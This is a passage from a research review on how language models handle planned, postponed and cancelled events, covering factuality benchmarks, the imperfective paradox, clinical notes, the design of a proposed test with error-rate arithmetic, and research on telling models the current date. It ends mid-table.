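The predicted labels removed two thirds of GPT-4's errors, although the model that produced them had a macro-F1 of only 47.1%. This is encouraging for adding a small labelling program to a larger system. However, every question was about an event that was not a fact, so a label expressing doubt was likely to point towards the right answer. The experiment included no matching questions about events that did happen, where a mistaken label could lead GPT-4 to wrongly deny the event.

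The answer key treats at least one unconfirmed claim as false. In an article about a bus bombing in the Philippines, people suspected extortion because the bus company had allegedly refused to pay protection money. One question is whether the bombing occurred because the company refused to pay, and the answer in the key is "No". The article leaves the motive open, but the format allowed only yes or no.

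### Recognising the future, and whose claim it is

A simpler task is to decide whether a sentence is about the future. In *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions*, Prashar, Shukla and Jatowt (2025) built a set of 19,540 Wikipedia sentences about well-known people, places and organisations, roughly half of them about the future. They hid the dates, modal verbs and phrases such as "plans to", so that a language model had to rely on the rest of the sentence. Llama 3 was right 76% of the time without examples and 93% after fine-tuning. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that is much smaller than Llama 3, reached 91%.

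So a model can learn this distinction from fewer than 16,000 sentences, even without the obvious clues. But most of the labels came from a classifier that Prashar and colleagues had trained on 6,800 hand-labelled sentences. They kept only the sentences it labelled with at least 70% confidence, fewer than one in five of those collected. Two people then checked 2,000 sentences, and the classifier's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.76. The 93% therefore partly measures how well the model reproduces the classifier's labels on sentences where the classifier was confident.

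TORQUE, published by Ning, Wu and colleagues in 2020, is a reading test with lists of events as answers. Given a short news passage, the reader has to list everything that has already finished, or everything that will happen in the future, and then answer more specific questions about the order of events. This suits anticipated events well, because a model that lists a planned vote among the finished events makes a visible error and usually also omits it from the future ones. RoBERTa gave exactly the right set of events for 51% of the questions, about 30 percentage points below people. The test is now old, but its questions about finished and future events would be easy to put to any current model about any preview.

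Neither test covers who is making the claim. FactBank does, with separate values for the author and for quoted sources. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, tested seven models on it, including OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The prompt contained FactBank's rules but no worked examples. In the better of two set-ups, a small fine-tuned model first found the events, and the large model then identified the sources and assigned the labels.

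R1 had the best overall F1, 72.0%, and o1 had the best F1 on the author's own position, 78.9%. The best earlier fine-tuned systems had reached 69.5% and 76.6%. This reverses the ranking in *Maven-Fact*, probably because the models were newer and were given the annotation rules. Unlike the scores in *Maven-Fact*, these pool all the labels instead of averaging over classes, so the common labels dominate them, much as they dominate accuracy.

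On sources quoted within the text, the best F1 was only 25.3%. Murzaku and Rambow sorted R1's 326 errors on these sources, and most had causes other than misread plans. In 123 cases the model gave the wrong source, often the author instead of the person quoted. In 77 it missed an event, and in 73 it marked an event that the annotators had not. The other 53 errors, or 16%, were wrong labels. These included future or uncommitted events that the model labeled true or probable when the correct label was "unknown", such as the buying in "Mary offered to buy an apple".

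The errors about sources still matter for anticipated events. If a model reads "the agency said it will launch the satellite" and attributes the commitment to the newspaper, it makes an interested party's promise look like an independent report. But even a perfect score would not show that a model separates plans from outcomes, because FactBank's labels do not separate them.

### "Was building" does not mean "built"

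In English, saying that an event was in progress does not always imply that it was completed. If a boy was running in the park, then he ran in the park. But if a carpenter was building a gazebo, he may not have built one, since he may have given up halfway. Linguists call this the *imperfective paradox*. Running is an *activity*, with no built-in end, so any stretch of it counts as running. Building a gazebo is an *accomplishment*, which is complete only when there is a gazebo.

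The sentence "The carpenter was building a gazebo" can be true even if no gazebo ever exists. To explain this, the linguist David Dowty proposed in the 1970s that such a sentence is true if the carpenter finishes in every possible world where things continue without interruption. The actual world need not be one of these.

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) turns this into a test with 100 verbs of each kind. Each verb appears in two sentences, one with an interruption and one without. Given one of these sentences, the model labels a second sentence, in the simple past, as true, false or unknown.

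| Condition | What the model reads | Second sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted accomplishment | The carpenter "was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame" | He built a gazebo | False |
| Interrupted activity | The athletes were running, but it started to hail | They ran | True |
| Open accomplishment | The carpenter was building a gazebo | He built a gazebo | Unknown |
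| Open activity | The athletes were running | They ran | True |

The basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician and make no common-sense assumptions. Even so, six of the seven small models tested (all seven to nine billion parameters) answered "true" for at least 94% of the open accomplishments. The exception was Qwen2.5, at 53%. A news summariser that made the same inference would turn "engineers were repairing the bridge" into "engineers repaired the bridge", which the source doesn't support.

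Mentioning the interruption helped, but the models still answered "true" for between 46% and 75% of the interrupted accomplishments. Many of their other answers were "unknown" instead of "false", which lowered their accuracy further, to between 3% and 47%. Answering "unknown" is a milder error and sometimes defensible, since a carpenter whose frame blows down may start again, but that doesn't justify saying that he built the gazebo.

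Ma and Miyao then tried three other prompts. In the first, they added a rule that "was building" does not imply completion but "was running" does imply running. In the second, they asked for step-by-step analysis. In the third, they told the model to first list three ways the action could take place without reaching its result. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of open accomplishments that the model wrongly took as completed, and the second is the percentage of open activities that it rightly accepted. A perfect model would score 0 / 100.

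| Model | Basic prompt | With the rule | Step by step | Imagined failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 / 98 | 45 / 99 | 33 / 65 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 56 / 66 | 11 / 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 / 97 | 9 / 72 | 3 / 37 | 0 / 2 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 98 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 13 / 44 | 0 / 10 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 94 | 100 / 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94 / 100 | 40 / 88 | 2 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
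| GLM-4 9B | 97 / 100 | 67 / 98 | 62 / 97 | 20 / 24 |

In the last column, Llama almost completely replaced one error with its opposite. It no longer claimed that anyone had built anything, but it also no longer accepted that people who were running had run. Testing only on unfinished accomplishments would have made the problem look solved. The prompt is partly responsible, because it requires three scenarios in which the athletes were running but did not run, and no such scenario exists.

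The trade-off was smaller with the milder prompts. The rule halved Llama's error without worsening its performance on activities, and reduced GLM's error by 30 points while worsening its performance on activities by two. The rule specifies the kind of verb that calls for caution, whereas the other prompts encourage caution in general. Its task was also made easier because its examples, building and running, are among the verbs in the test. However, it had almost no effect on Mistral and DeepSeek.

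Larger models did much better on the basic prompt. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of assumed completion was 100% at 1.5 billion parameters, 53% at 7 billion, 61% at 14 billion, 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. The rate rose twice as size increased, although Ma and Miyao call the relation monotonic. The models above 7 billion still accepted at least 92% of the open activities, so the improvement was not just a general tendency to reject more. The largest model still gave the correct "false" for only 43% of explicit interruptions.

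Ma and Miyao suspect that models assume success because writers mostly mention a goal when somebody reached it, so models learn to expect the result. In support, they report that models did worst on verbs of creation, such as "build", and best on verbs of motion towards a goal, such as "cross". But there were only eight motion verbs, so a single verb moves that average by more than twelve points. They also argue that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" internally but don't use it when answering. Their evidence comes from BERT, which was not one of the models that gave the answers, and from a correlation across just four groups of verbs.

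The correct answers in this test come from semantic theory, and ordinary readers may be less strict. The people who judged FactBank's sentences took into account how likely a plan was to succeed, and most would probably assume that someone who was drawing a circle finished it. Context can also settle what grammar leaves open. *CoRE* (2025) is a test built on short stories about people pursuing goals. In one example, the question is whether Sam achieved the goal of sleeping at night, regardless of whether the text says that Sam "slept well" or "was sleeping well". The strict answer is still the better default for a news summary, because readers can assume for themselves that the engineers finished, but can't easily undo that assumption once the summary has stated it as fact.

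### Plans in hospital notes

Doctors' notes mention many treatments that someone has ordered, recommended or booked, but not all of them take place, so researchers who process these notes have long had labels for the difference. According to *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*, a public challenge in 2012 classed medical events as factual, conditional, possible or proposed. *A frame semantic overview of NLP-based information extraction for cancer-related EHR notes* (2019), a review of work on cancer records, lists procedure statuses that include scheduled, planned, completed, refused and declined. These are similar to the seven statuses of the council's vote, and "refused" is a useful addition because a patient can stop a procedure that everyone else has agreed on.

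Other collections record time and certainty separately, as the Italian FactA exercise did. CMED, described in *Cross- & multi-lingual medication detection*, has over 500 clinical notes in which each medication change has one label for timing and another for certainty. *Hybrid natural language processing tool for semantic annotation of medical texts* describes a Spanish project that labelled procedures as past, future or hypothetical, but had too few hypothetical cases to train a model on them. Encyclopedia text has the same shortage of rare classes.

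There is some evidence that language models mistake anticipated events for events that happened, but it is modest. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a model read hospital notes to find patients who already lived in a care facility. At one hospital system it wrongly flagged 21 patients, and in three of these cases the note only recommended future placement in rehabilitation or assisted living. In *irAE-GPT*, GPT models searched records for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Reviewers examined 261 notes behind the false alarms, and 44 of them (17%) involved side effects that were hypothetical, uncertain or merely possible, or that belonged to someone other than the patient. That category is wider than plans, so plans alone account for at most 17% of the notes.

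Summaries of emergency visits can overstate plans or understate them. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise the notes from 100 visits. Doctors compared the summaries with the notes and found ten statements that contradicted them. One concerned the painkiller acetaminophen, which a doctor had ordered but the patient never received. In another case, GPT-4 wrote only that the patient had been advised to get a colonoscopy, although the appointment was already booked. Understating a plan in this way could lead to a duplicate booking or leave a patient unaware of an appointment.

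Inventing plans was a more common fault in those summaries. In 11 instances, GPT-4 added details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, compared with that single case of a drug ordered but not given. The model dates from 2023, and the sample is too small to give a reliable rate for either error. But a check that looks only for plans reported as completed would miss the invented appointments, because they are written as future events, as plans should be.

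The newest of these studies, *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), describes an entry in a contest to build timelines of cancer drugs from patients' notes. Systems had to label each drug treatment as beginning, ending or taking place on a certain date. The answer key caused trouble because it had no category for a treatment that was only scheduled, even though delays and dose changes often make chemotherapy depart from its schedule.

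Zhang and colleagues tested Google's medical model MedGemma and several sizes of Qwen3, both from 2025. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering raised its score. On the patients used for development, the 14-billion-parameter version went from 0.418 to 0.595. They attribute most of the gain to self-checking. For instance, one model's reasoning included a reminder that "status post" refers to something in the past. The same version scored higher still when fine-tuned without such reasoning, and that system won the contest with a score of 0.678 on new patients.

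Some errors remained when the models reasoned, including confusion about whether to include scheduled treatments. The team's instructions may have contributed. They use the order "Start ipilimumab on today's date" as an example of a treatment that began that day, but a doctor's order doesn't prove that the patient received the drug. Zhang and colleagues found that the annotators of the official timelines had also handled scheduled events inconsistently. A model that always left out treatments that hadn't yet been given would therefore gain points on some patients and lose them on others, and fine-tuning on those timelines would teach it both to include such treatments and to leave them out.

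## Testing whether models know how scheduled events turned out

A model given no text to read can answer a question about the council's vote only from what it learned in training. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) deal with time, and most measure how well a model calculates with dates, recalls when events happened or keeps up with changing facts. None of those described here starts from a list of announcements and checks what the model reports about each outcome, so a researcher who wants to measure false occurrences has to build a new test.

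### Calculating with dates

Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) designed *Test of Time* to measure reasoning about time separately from memory. They generated 2,800 ordering questions from random networks of invented relations, with codes in place of names. A typical question is "Immediately before E59, which entity was the R20 of E6?", and the prompt lists every fact needed to answer it, with start and end dates. They used codes because names let a model rely on what it already knows. Google's Gemini Advanced correctly identified Chelsea's previous coach from a dated list, but got the same question wrong when codes replaced the coaches' names. Another 1,850 questions require arithmetic, such as finding the earliest day to renew a driving licence that expires on 18 May 2017 if renewal opens 117 days ahead.

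The published scores are for models from 2024. GPT-4 was right on 88% of time-zone questions but only 16% of questions about the time between two dates, and the best of the three models put entities in chronological order correctly 36% of the time. Newer tests of similar skills show that models have improved on much of this. *PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) reports that GPT-5 converted untidy dates such as "Mar.31.2026, 19:34:23 Tue" into a standard format with 89% to 98% accuracy, depending on the prompt. Models still have trouble ordering long chains of events. In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models and found that accuracy fell steadily as they added events and more complicated relations. They also checked each step of the reasoning and found that mid-sized models reached right answers through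 invalid steps at a rate of about 28%.

Handling scheduled events requires these skills, but they are only a small part of the problem. Every relation listed in Test of Time held within its invented world, and nothing in it is planned and then dropped. A model with a perfect score could work out that the date of the council's vote has passed and still report, without evidence, that the council voted.

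Training on such questions is unlikely to help much either. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six models of up to 12 billion parameters on Test of Time and on a second benchmark, TRAM. The models gained 7 to 23 percentage points on new questions from the set they had trained on. On questions of the same kind from the other benchmark, their scores changed by between −3 and +1 points. Abbood and colleagues conclude that temporal benchmarks largely reward models for remembering how time typically works. That knowledge can mislead models about whether a scheduled event happened, because such events typically go ahead.

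### Remembering when something happened

TimeShift, a test from *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024), does depend on memory. It covers over 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024, each with a headline, four paraphrases and an exact date. Herel and colleagues put a date in front of the headline, as in "It is 5 July, 2023. Meta launches Threads", and compute the probability the model assigns to the whole text, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. They compare years first and take the most probable one as the model's answer. If the year is right, they compare months in the same way, and then days.

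The best model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, got the year right for 55% of events. Its chance of getting the full date right is the product of the three stages:

```
55.2% (year) x 42.1% (month) x 9.0% (day) = 2.1%
```

The version of the same model trained to follow instructions got the year right only 44% of the time. Herel and colleagues suspect that this training weakens the model's memory of particular dates. They also found that even large models often stopped giving the right date when the headline was paraphrased. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

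TimeShift tests whether a model knows when an event happened, and assumes that it did happen. Its events come from news reports, and it has no category for postponed or cancelled ones. A model can also get the date right from a preview alone. For example, a model that had seen only an announcement that Threads would launch on 5 July 2023 could score as well as one that had seen reports of the launch. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which uses questions about news to find where a model's knowledge stops, avoids this problem by rejecting questions about scheduled events. That is sensible for locating a cutoff, but it leaves out the events needed to test whether models know how scheduled events turned out.

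### Facts that change, and events that never happened

FreshQA comes closer. Its maintainers issue dated versions with current answers. *HalluLens* (2025) describes its four types of question. Three differ in how quickly their answers change (never, over several years, or within a year or so), and the fourth rests on a false premise that the model has to reject. One example asks for the text of the tweet that Donald Trump posted in 2022 after Elon Musk lifted his ban from Twitter. Musk did lift the ban that year, and many people expected Trump to return, but he posted nothing until August 2023. A model that makes up a tweet is reporting an event that people expected as one that happened.

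Overall scores on FreshQA don't show how well models handle questions with a false premise. *Search From the Start* (2026) used 500 questions from the 21 April 2026 version to test small models trained from the outset to use a search engine. The 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 26% of all questions correctly, but only 5% of those with a false premise. Larger models do much better overall. According to *LiveNewsBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 74.3% on FreshQA without searching. Scores with search vary with the material found. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored between 39% and 61% on FreshQA questions in four conditions with retrieved documents.

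Even the false-premise questions are only a partial test. They mix mistaken assumptions about expected events with other kinds of mistaken assumption. They also lack matching questions about similar events that did happen, so a model that objected to everything would do well if these questions were scored separately.

### The missing figure in WorldReasoner

The benchmark *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models forecast, using 345 questions whose answers are now known. To judge a forecaster's reasoning, it uses a model-written history of the dated events that led to each outcome. Human reviewers checked 492 entries in these histories. One reason they could give for rejecting an entry was *PredictionNotEvent*, meaning that it "describes a forecast or prediction, not a historical occurrence".

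The published results don't state how often reviewers used it:

| Reviewers' verdict | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 336 | 68.3% |
| The cited source does not support the event | 60 | 12.2% |
| Real event, wrong date | 27 | 5.5% |
| Fabricated | 26 | 5.3% |
| Skipped or impossible to verify | 43 | 8.7% |

These rows already add up to 492, so either the reviewers rejected nothing as a forecast, or Chi and colleagues counted such entries under another heading. A reviewer could reasonably have chosen the second row, for instance, because an article that predicts an event does not support the claim that it happened. The list of reasons grew out of a pilot session, which hints that reviewers had seen at least one such forecast, but we can't calculate the rate of forecast errors from these figures. The figures do show that nearly a quarter of the entries in a model-written history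 were factually wrong in some way, although the model could consult articles published after the outcome.

### Collecting the events

A direct test should start from announcements. Before looking up any outcomes, the researcher lists every event from sources such as council agendas, launch schedules and a concert season's programme. Starting from news reports would bring in mostly events that took place, because a cancelled committee vote rarely makes the news. If the list contains too few cancellations, the researcher can add more from organisers' notices, matched to the other events by type and amount of publicity. Without this matching, a model could do well by learning that outdoor concerts are cancelled more often than elections.

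Existing collections of disrupted events, used in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), test whether a prompt can make a model ignore later events, rather than whether the model knows how the events turned out. The correct year for the Tokyo Olympics in these tests is therefore 2020, not 2021.

Each event then needs a record of its outcome and the dated evidence for it, like the record proposed earlier for the satellite launch. For a cancelled or postponed event, the evidence can be a notice from the organisers or a reliable news report. Events whose outcome stays "unknown" don't count towards the error rates.

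A test should include two questions about each postponed event. If the satellite due to launch on 14 March launched on 17 March, then on 20 March the correct answer to "Has the satellite been launched?" is yes, and the correct answer to "Was it launched on 14 March?" is no. A model that answers yes to both has probably relied on the original schedule. The scoring method in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) is useful here. It checks the answer and the date given with it separately, and its strictest measure gives credit only if both are right.

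It also helps to ask the model when the event was due. If it can't give the date, it may never have learned about the announcement. In that case, its denial that the event happened has a different cause from a denial by a model that can give the date.

### Varying the date and the wording

The same event should appear with several question dates, each stated in the prompt. For the council's vote, these could be the Thursday before, the Monday after and a day one year later. A model that gives the same answer for all three dates is ignoring the date. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) used questions that depend on the date, such as "Did Tom wash a mug in the kitchen yesterday?", but its prompts listed the events, all of which had already happened. A direct test should include some events that are still in the future.

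The wording should vary too, because people often build an assumption into a question. In the table, the second question assumes that the vote took place, and the third assumes that it didn't.

| Question asked on 9 March | If the council voted | If it dropped the vote |
|---|---|---|
| "Did the council vote on the budget on Friday?" | Yes | No, it dropped the vote |
| "What was the result of Friday's budget vote?" | The result | There was no vote |
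| "Why did the council drop Friday's budget vote?" | It didn't | The reason |

Every event should get all three questions, whatever its outcome. A model that accepts whatever the user assumes will falsely report that some events happened when asked the second question, and falsely deny that others happened when asked the third. If the test used only the second question, a model that contradicted every user would look well informed.

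A correct answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence that a model knows the fact. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context and wording affect what models can recall, counts a fact as known only if the model gives it in response to two different wordings. The same rule suits this test. The researcher should also report the error rate for each wording, because an average would not show that a model fails only when the question contains an assumption.

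Another problem is that a model can guess when a question has only two possible answers. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of a tennis semi-final, where a model that names either player has an even chance of being right. Guessing works much better when the question is whether a scheduled event took place, because the answer is usually "yes".

### Working out the error rates

Suppose a test has 200 events. By the question date, 100 have taken place, 50 have been cancelled, and 50 are not yet due. When asked the neutral question, a model answers "happened" for 95 of the events that took place, 30 of the cancelled ones and 5 of those not yet due.

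```
events that took place, reported as such     95 / 100  = 95%
false occurrences among cancelled events     30 / 50   = 60%
false occurrences among events not yet due    5 / 50   = 10%
false occurrences in both groups together    35 / 100  = 35%
wrong answers among all "happened" answers   35 / 130  = 27%
```

The model looks excellent on the events that took place. In the other 100 cases, it wrongly reports 35 events as having happened. The rates for cancelled events and events not yet due should stay separate because they suggest different faults. This model seems to compare dates fairly well, since it seldom reports that a future event has happened. Its main weakness is with cancelled events whose date has passed. The combined 35% rate also depends on the mix of cases. With 90 cancelled events and 10 not yet due, the same model would score 55%.

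With only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 35% runs from about 26% to 45%, so another model with 30% would not be clearly better.

The test also doesn't measure the error rate that users would see. If organisers cancel only 5% of announced events and people ask about each one equally often, about 3% of this model's "happened" answers about events whose date has passed would be wrong. The test includes so many cancellations because a realistic sample would need to be very large to contain enough of them. People who ask about a cancelled event still get a false answer 60% of the time.

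The 95 right answers may include many lucky guesses. Suppose that the model knows the outcome for a share *k* of past events, equally often for cancelled events and for those that took place, and that it guesses "happened" for a share *g* of the rest:

```
events that took place:   k + (1 - k) x g = 0.95
cancelled events:             (1 - k) x g = 0.60
```

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *k* = 0.35, which makes *g* about 0.92. On these assumptions, the model knew only 35 of the 100 outcomes, and its other 60 right answers were guesses that turned out to be correct. However, cancellations may leave fewer traces in the training data than events that go ahead. If the model knew of no cancellations at all, the same results would fit a guessing rate of 60%, and only 7 or 8 of the 95 right answers would be lucky guesses.

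The test can also include events announced before the model's knowledge cutoff but scheduled for at least several months after it. The gap is needed because stated cutoffs are unreliable. Without search, the model can't know how these events turned out, so any answer of "happened" is unsupported, and the share of such answers directly measures the guessing rate.

### Denials and abstentions

The five real events that the model did not report could be false denials or *abstentions*, where the model declines to say whether the event happened and gives a reason. The difference matters when trying to reduce false occurrences. Suppose that after more training, the model says "happened" for 60, 5 and 0 events in the three groups. False occurrences have fallen from 35 to 5. If the model says the other 40 real events did not happen, the training has removed 30 false statements and added at least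 35. If it says it can't tell, it makes no false statements about those events, but it leaves unanswered 40 questions that it may have been able to answer before. A score that counts only "happened" answers is the same in both cases.

*LLMLagBench* found that Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, refused nearly all questions about events from 2025. A marking scheme that gave zero for both refusals and invented answers would score it about the same as a model that made everything up. The benchmark also shows how a denial can pass for a sensible answer. A model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might respond that he "is still alive as of 2025". Foreman died on 21 March 2025, but the response is reasonable given the model's training data, and some graders might mark it generously.

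Models can also be too quick to treat an event as cancelled. In *ProEvent* (2026), models updated a user's list of events based on chat messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 removed 54% of the events that it should have removed, but only 38% of its removals were correct. The messages were in the model's context, so it misread them rather than misremembered them. Still, the result is a reason to count "cancelled" answers about real events separately from vaguer denials.

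For each group of events, the results should give the number of answers in each of five categories: happened, did not happen, cancelled or postponed, not yet due, and abstained. "Not yet due" needs its own category because that answer, when given after the due date, suggests a mistake about the present date.

### Leaks and stale scores

The wording of a question can reveal the outcome. A researcher who knows how each event ended may write "the planned concert" mainly for concerts that were cancelled and "the concert" for the rest. A question that gives the new date of a postponed launch also reveals the delay. To guard against this, researchers can have someone write the questions from the announcements alone. They can also test the questions on an older model whose training data end before the announcements. That model should answer "happened" about equally often for events that took place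 and for matched events that did not. If the rates differ clearly, the questions probably reveal the outcomes, or the events are poorly matched.

Scores also become less informative as newer models learn the answers. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA but 20.5% on *LiveNewsBench*, which uses recent news. FreshQA is easier partly because some of its answers never change, but *LiveNewsBench* found that models could often rely on memory even for questions meant to need recent information. A direct test has the same weakness. A model trained after the test's cancellations became widely known will less often say that the cancelled events happened, even if it still assumes that every other announced event went ahead.

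Chi and colleagues tried to correct for this in WorldReasoner. Without any tools, GPT-5.4 was right on 69.2% of 120 forecasting questions. After they removed the 65 questions that had opened before its training cutoff in August 2025, it was right on 52.7% of the remaining 55. They attribute the difference to memorised facts. That may be only part of the reason, because most of the benchmark's questions were settled in December 2025 or later, after the model's training data ended. The older questions may also have been easier to predict.

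A direct test should add newly announced events regularly and compare models only on events due after the latest of their cutoffs. Each item must also keep its question date. Otherwise, an event labeled "not yet due" in March will still have that label in the answer key in June, and a model that correctly reports that it happened will be marked wrong.

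## Telling the model today's date

A test of scheduled events puts the question date in the prompt, but models do not always use it. In November 2025, a day before the release of Google's Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025 and it rejected the date, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’ after refusing to believe it* (2025). Karpathy wrote on X that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

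Karpathy's date was a user's claim, and it conflicted with everything in the training data. A model can also accept the date and then fail to apply it. *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a post by Karl_Ernst on Google's developer forum, quotes Gemini 2.5's review of a long document. The review gives the current date correctly as 3 April 2025, but it also contains an objection to the document treating the Southern California fires of January 2025 as a past event, a suggestion to rewrite events from January to March as "future possibilities", and a question about whether the document is a scenario set in the near future. Users of Gemini 3 saw something similar in early 2026, when its visible reasoning treated search results about current news as hypothetical or as a test, although its final answers were usually reasonable.

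Whether a model gets the date right can depend on the product as well as the model. Users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's web app but was a year behind in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One user attributed the difference to the web app's tools, which can look up the date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was converting a website with Google's coding tool, which offered to add supporting links and then invented them. Its explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. The Gemini web app gave the same user real, current links. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is.

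Developers commonly write the date into the system prompt. Tabbit, a software vendor, reproduces lines that Google suggests for Gemini 3 Flash, including "Remember it is 2026 this year" and a statement that the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Tabbit adds that the application should fill in the year each time it runs, since a fixed year would be wrong from New Year's Day. In these lines, Google also tells the model to follow the date when it writes search queries. That should help the model search for the right year's budget vote, but the lines don't cover what it should conclude from an old preview.

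### Two measures of the current year

If a model is told the date and then asked for it, a correct answer shows only that it can repeat the date. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University published *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, which also measures whether the date affects a model's grammar.

Their first measure is the *stated year*, the year a model gives when asked. They use ten requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year", then average the years in the replies and round the result.

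The second is the *tense-based year*. The model has to continue the phrase "In [year] there", and the researchers record how probable it makes each possible next word. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because "In 2027 there is" may introduce an election scheduled for that year. The tense-based year is the first year for which the present and future words are together more probable than the past ones. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

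```
phrase            was + were    is + are + will
In 2021 there        0.71            0.22
In 2022 there        0.54            0.39
In 2023 there        0.37            0.56    <- tense-based year: 2023
In 2024 there        0.16            0.77
```

The researchers applied this to 13 *base models*, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. In each model, the five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average. The tense-based year differed from the year a model's training data ended by 0.85 years on average. It was correct for four models, one or two years early for eight, and one year late for one.

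The two measures depend on different parts of training. The evidence comes from OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. These models are pretrained first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. The tense-based year of the one-billion-parameter model was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Counting how often each tense follows "In [year] there" in the same texts gives 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Later fine-tuning hardly changed the tense-based year.

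After pretraining, the years the small model gave in response to the ten requests averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it gave 2023 every time, the most frequent year in those conversations. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to the years in the examples, it answered 2223. A fairly small set of conversations can therefore teach a model to give almost any year as the current one, at least when asked directly.

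### What the system prompt changed

The researchers fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt giving the current year as 2023. They then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250 and measured both the year the model stated and the year implied by its use of tense. The stated year matched the prompt for 94.6% of the 351 target years, while the tense-based year matched for 1.7%. For a version fine-tuned without such a system prompt, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Training the model to use the prompt therefore greatly improved the accuracy of its stated year but had almost no effect on its use of tense.

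The 1.7% understates how well the method would work in ordinary use. The tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match at most 12 of the 351 targets, or 3.4%. Most of the failures were for years that no operator would put in a chatbot's prompt. Some researchers do ask models to answer as if from an earlier year, but they do so to exclude later knowledge. A company updating a model usually needs to move it forward by a year or two. When the target was 2029, six years after the small model's training data ended, the model's tense-based year matched it.

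That match is less impressive than it sounds, because the tense-based year is only the first year in which the present and future words become more probable than the past ones. The study also scores the tenses over the whole range from 1900 to 2250 against an ideal pattern, with the past before the target year and the present or future from then on. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always gave the two groups equal probability would score about 0.69. With the 2029 prompt, the model scored 0.91, so it must have strongly preferred the wrong tense for many other years.

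Larger models gave mixed results. The table shows the percentage of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly when the year was in its system prompt.

| Model | Stated year correct (%) | Tense-based year correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6 | 31.1 |
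| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100.0 | 53.3 |

The study's conclusion that prompting fails to shift the tense-based year across model families and sizes seems too strong. The largest Qwen model matched 187 target years exactly, far too many if its tense-based year had stayed near the end of its training data. In two models, the system prompt changed the tense more reliably than it changed the answer to the direct question. Some of the low figures for the stated year may be due to the measure, which averages ten replies, so one story set in another year can prevent an exact match.

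In the table, neither measure predicts the other. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters gave the right year every time, but its tense followed the prompt for only four target years. A developer who checks a system prompt by asking the model for the date would find no problem. None of these models is close in size to the leading chatbots of late 2026, and the results don't improve steadily enough with size to justify a guess about how those chatbots would perform.

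### Fine-tuning and editing the model

The researchers also tried changing the small model itself. They fine-tuned eight versions on conversations in which they had shifted all the years by a fixed number, and they tried *weight editing*, which alters a selected group of parameters directly instead of training the whole model. They aimed one kind of edit at the stated year and another at the link between years and tenses. The table shows results for six of the eight targets. Each cell gives the stated year, then the tense-based year.

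| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
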